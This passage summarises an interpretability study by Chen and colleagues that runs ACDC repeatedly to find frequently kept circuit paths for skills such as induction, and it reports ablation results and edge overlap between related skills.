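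Chen and colleagues also use "effect" in an unusual sense. They run ACDC repeatedly on small groups of texts and record how often it keeps each path. A path counts towards a skill, such as induction, if ACDC keeps it for the original text but for neither of two altered versions, one with only the background context and one with only the last token. The path's score is the share of samples in which this happens, so it measures how regularly the path appears, not how much it changes the output.

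Without the 466 high-scoring induction paths, the model gave its original answer on none of the induction texts, compared with 29% after removing 500 random paths. Removing only 50 random paths lowered the figure to 58%, so the model is sensitive to this kind of removal in general.

The frequent paths also overlapped more between related skills than whole circuits did. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also appeared in the paths for attending to the previous token, compared with 19% for circuits from ACDC alone. Not every pair of tasks overlapped this much. The paths for completing a later year shared 68% of their edges with the previous-token paths but only 13% with the induction paths.
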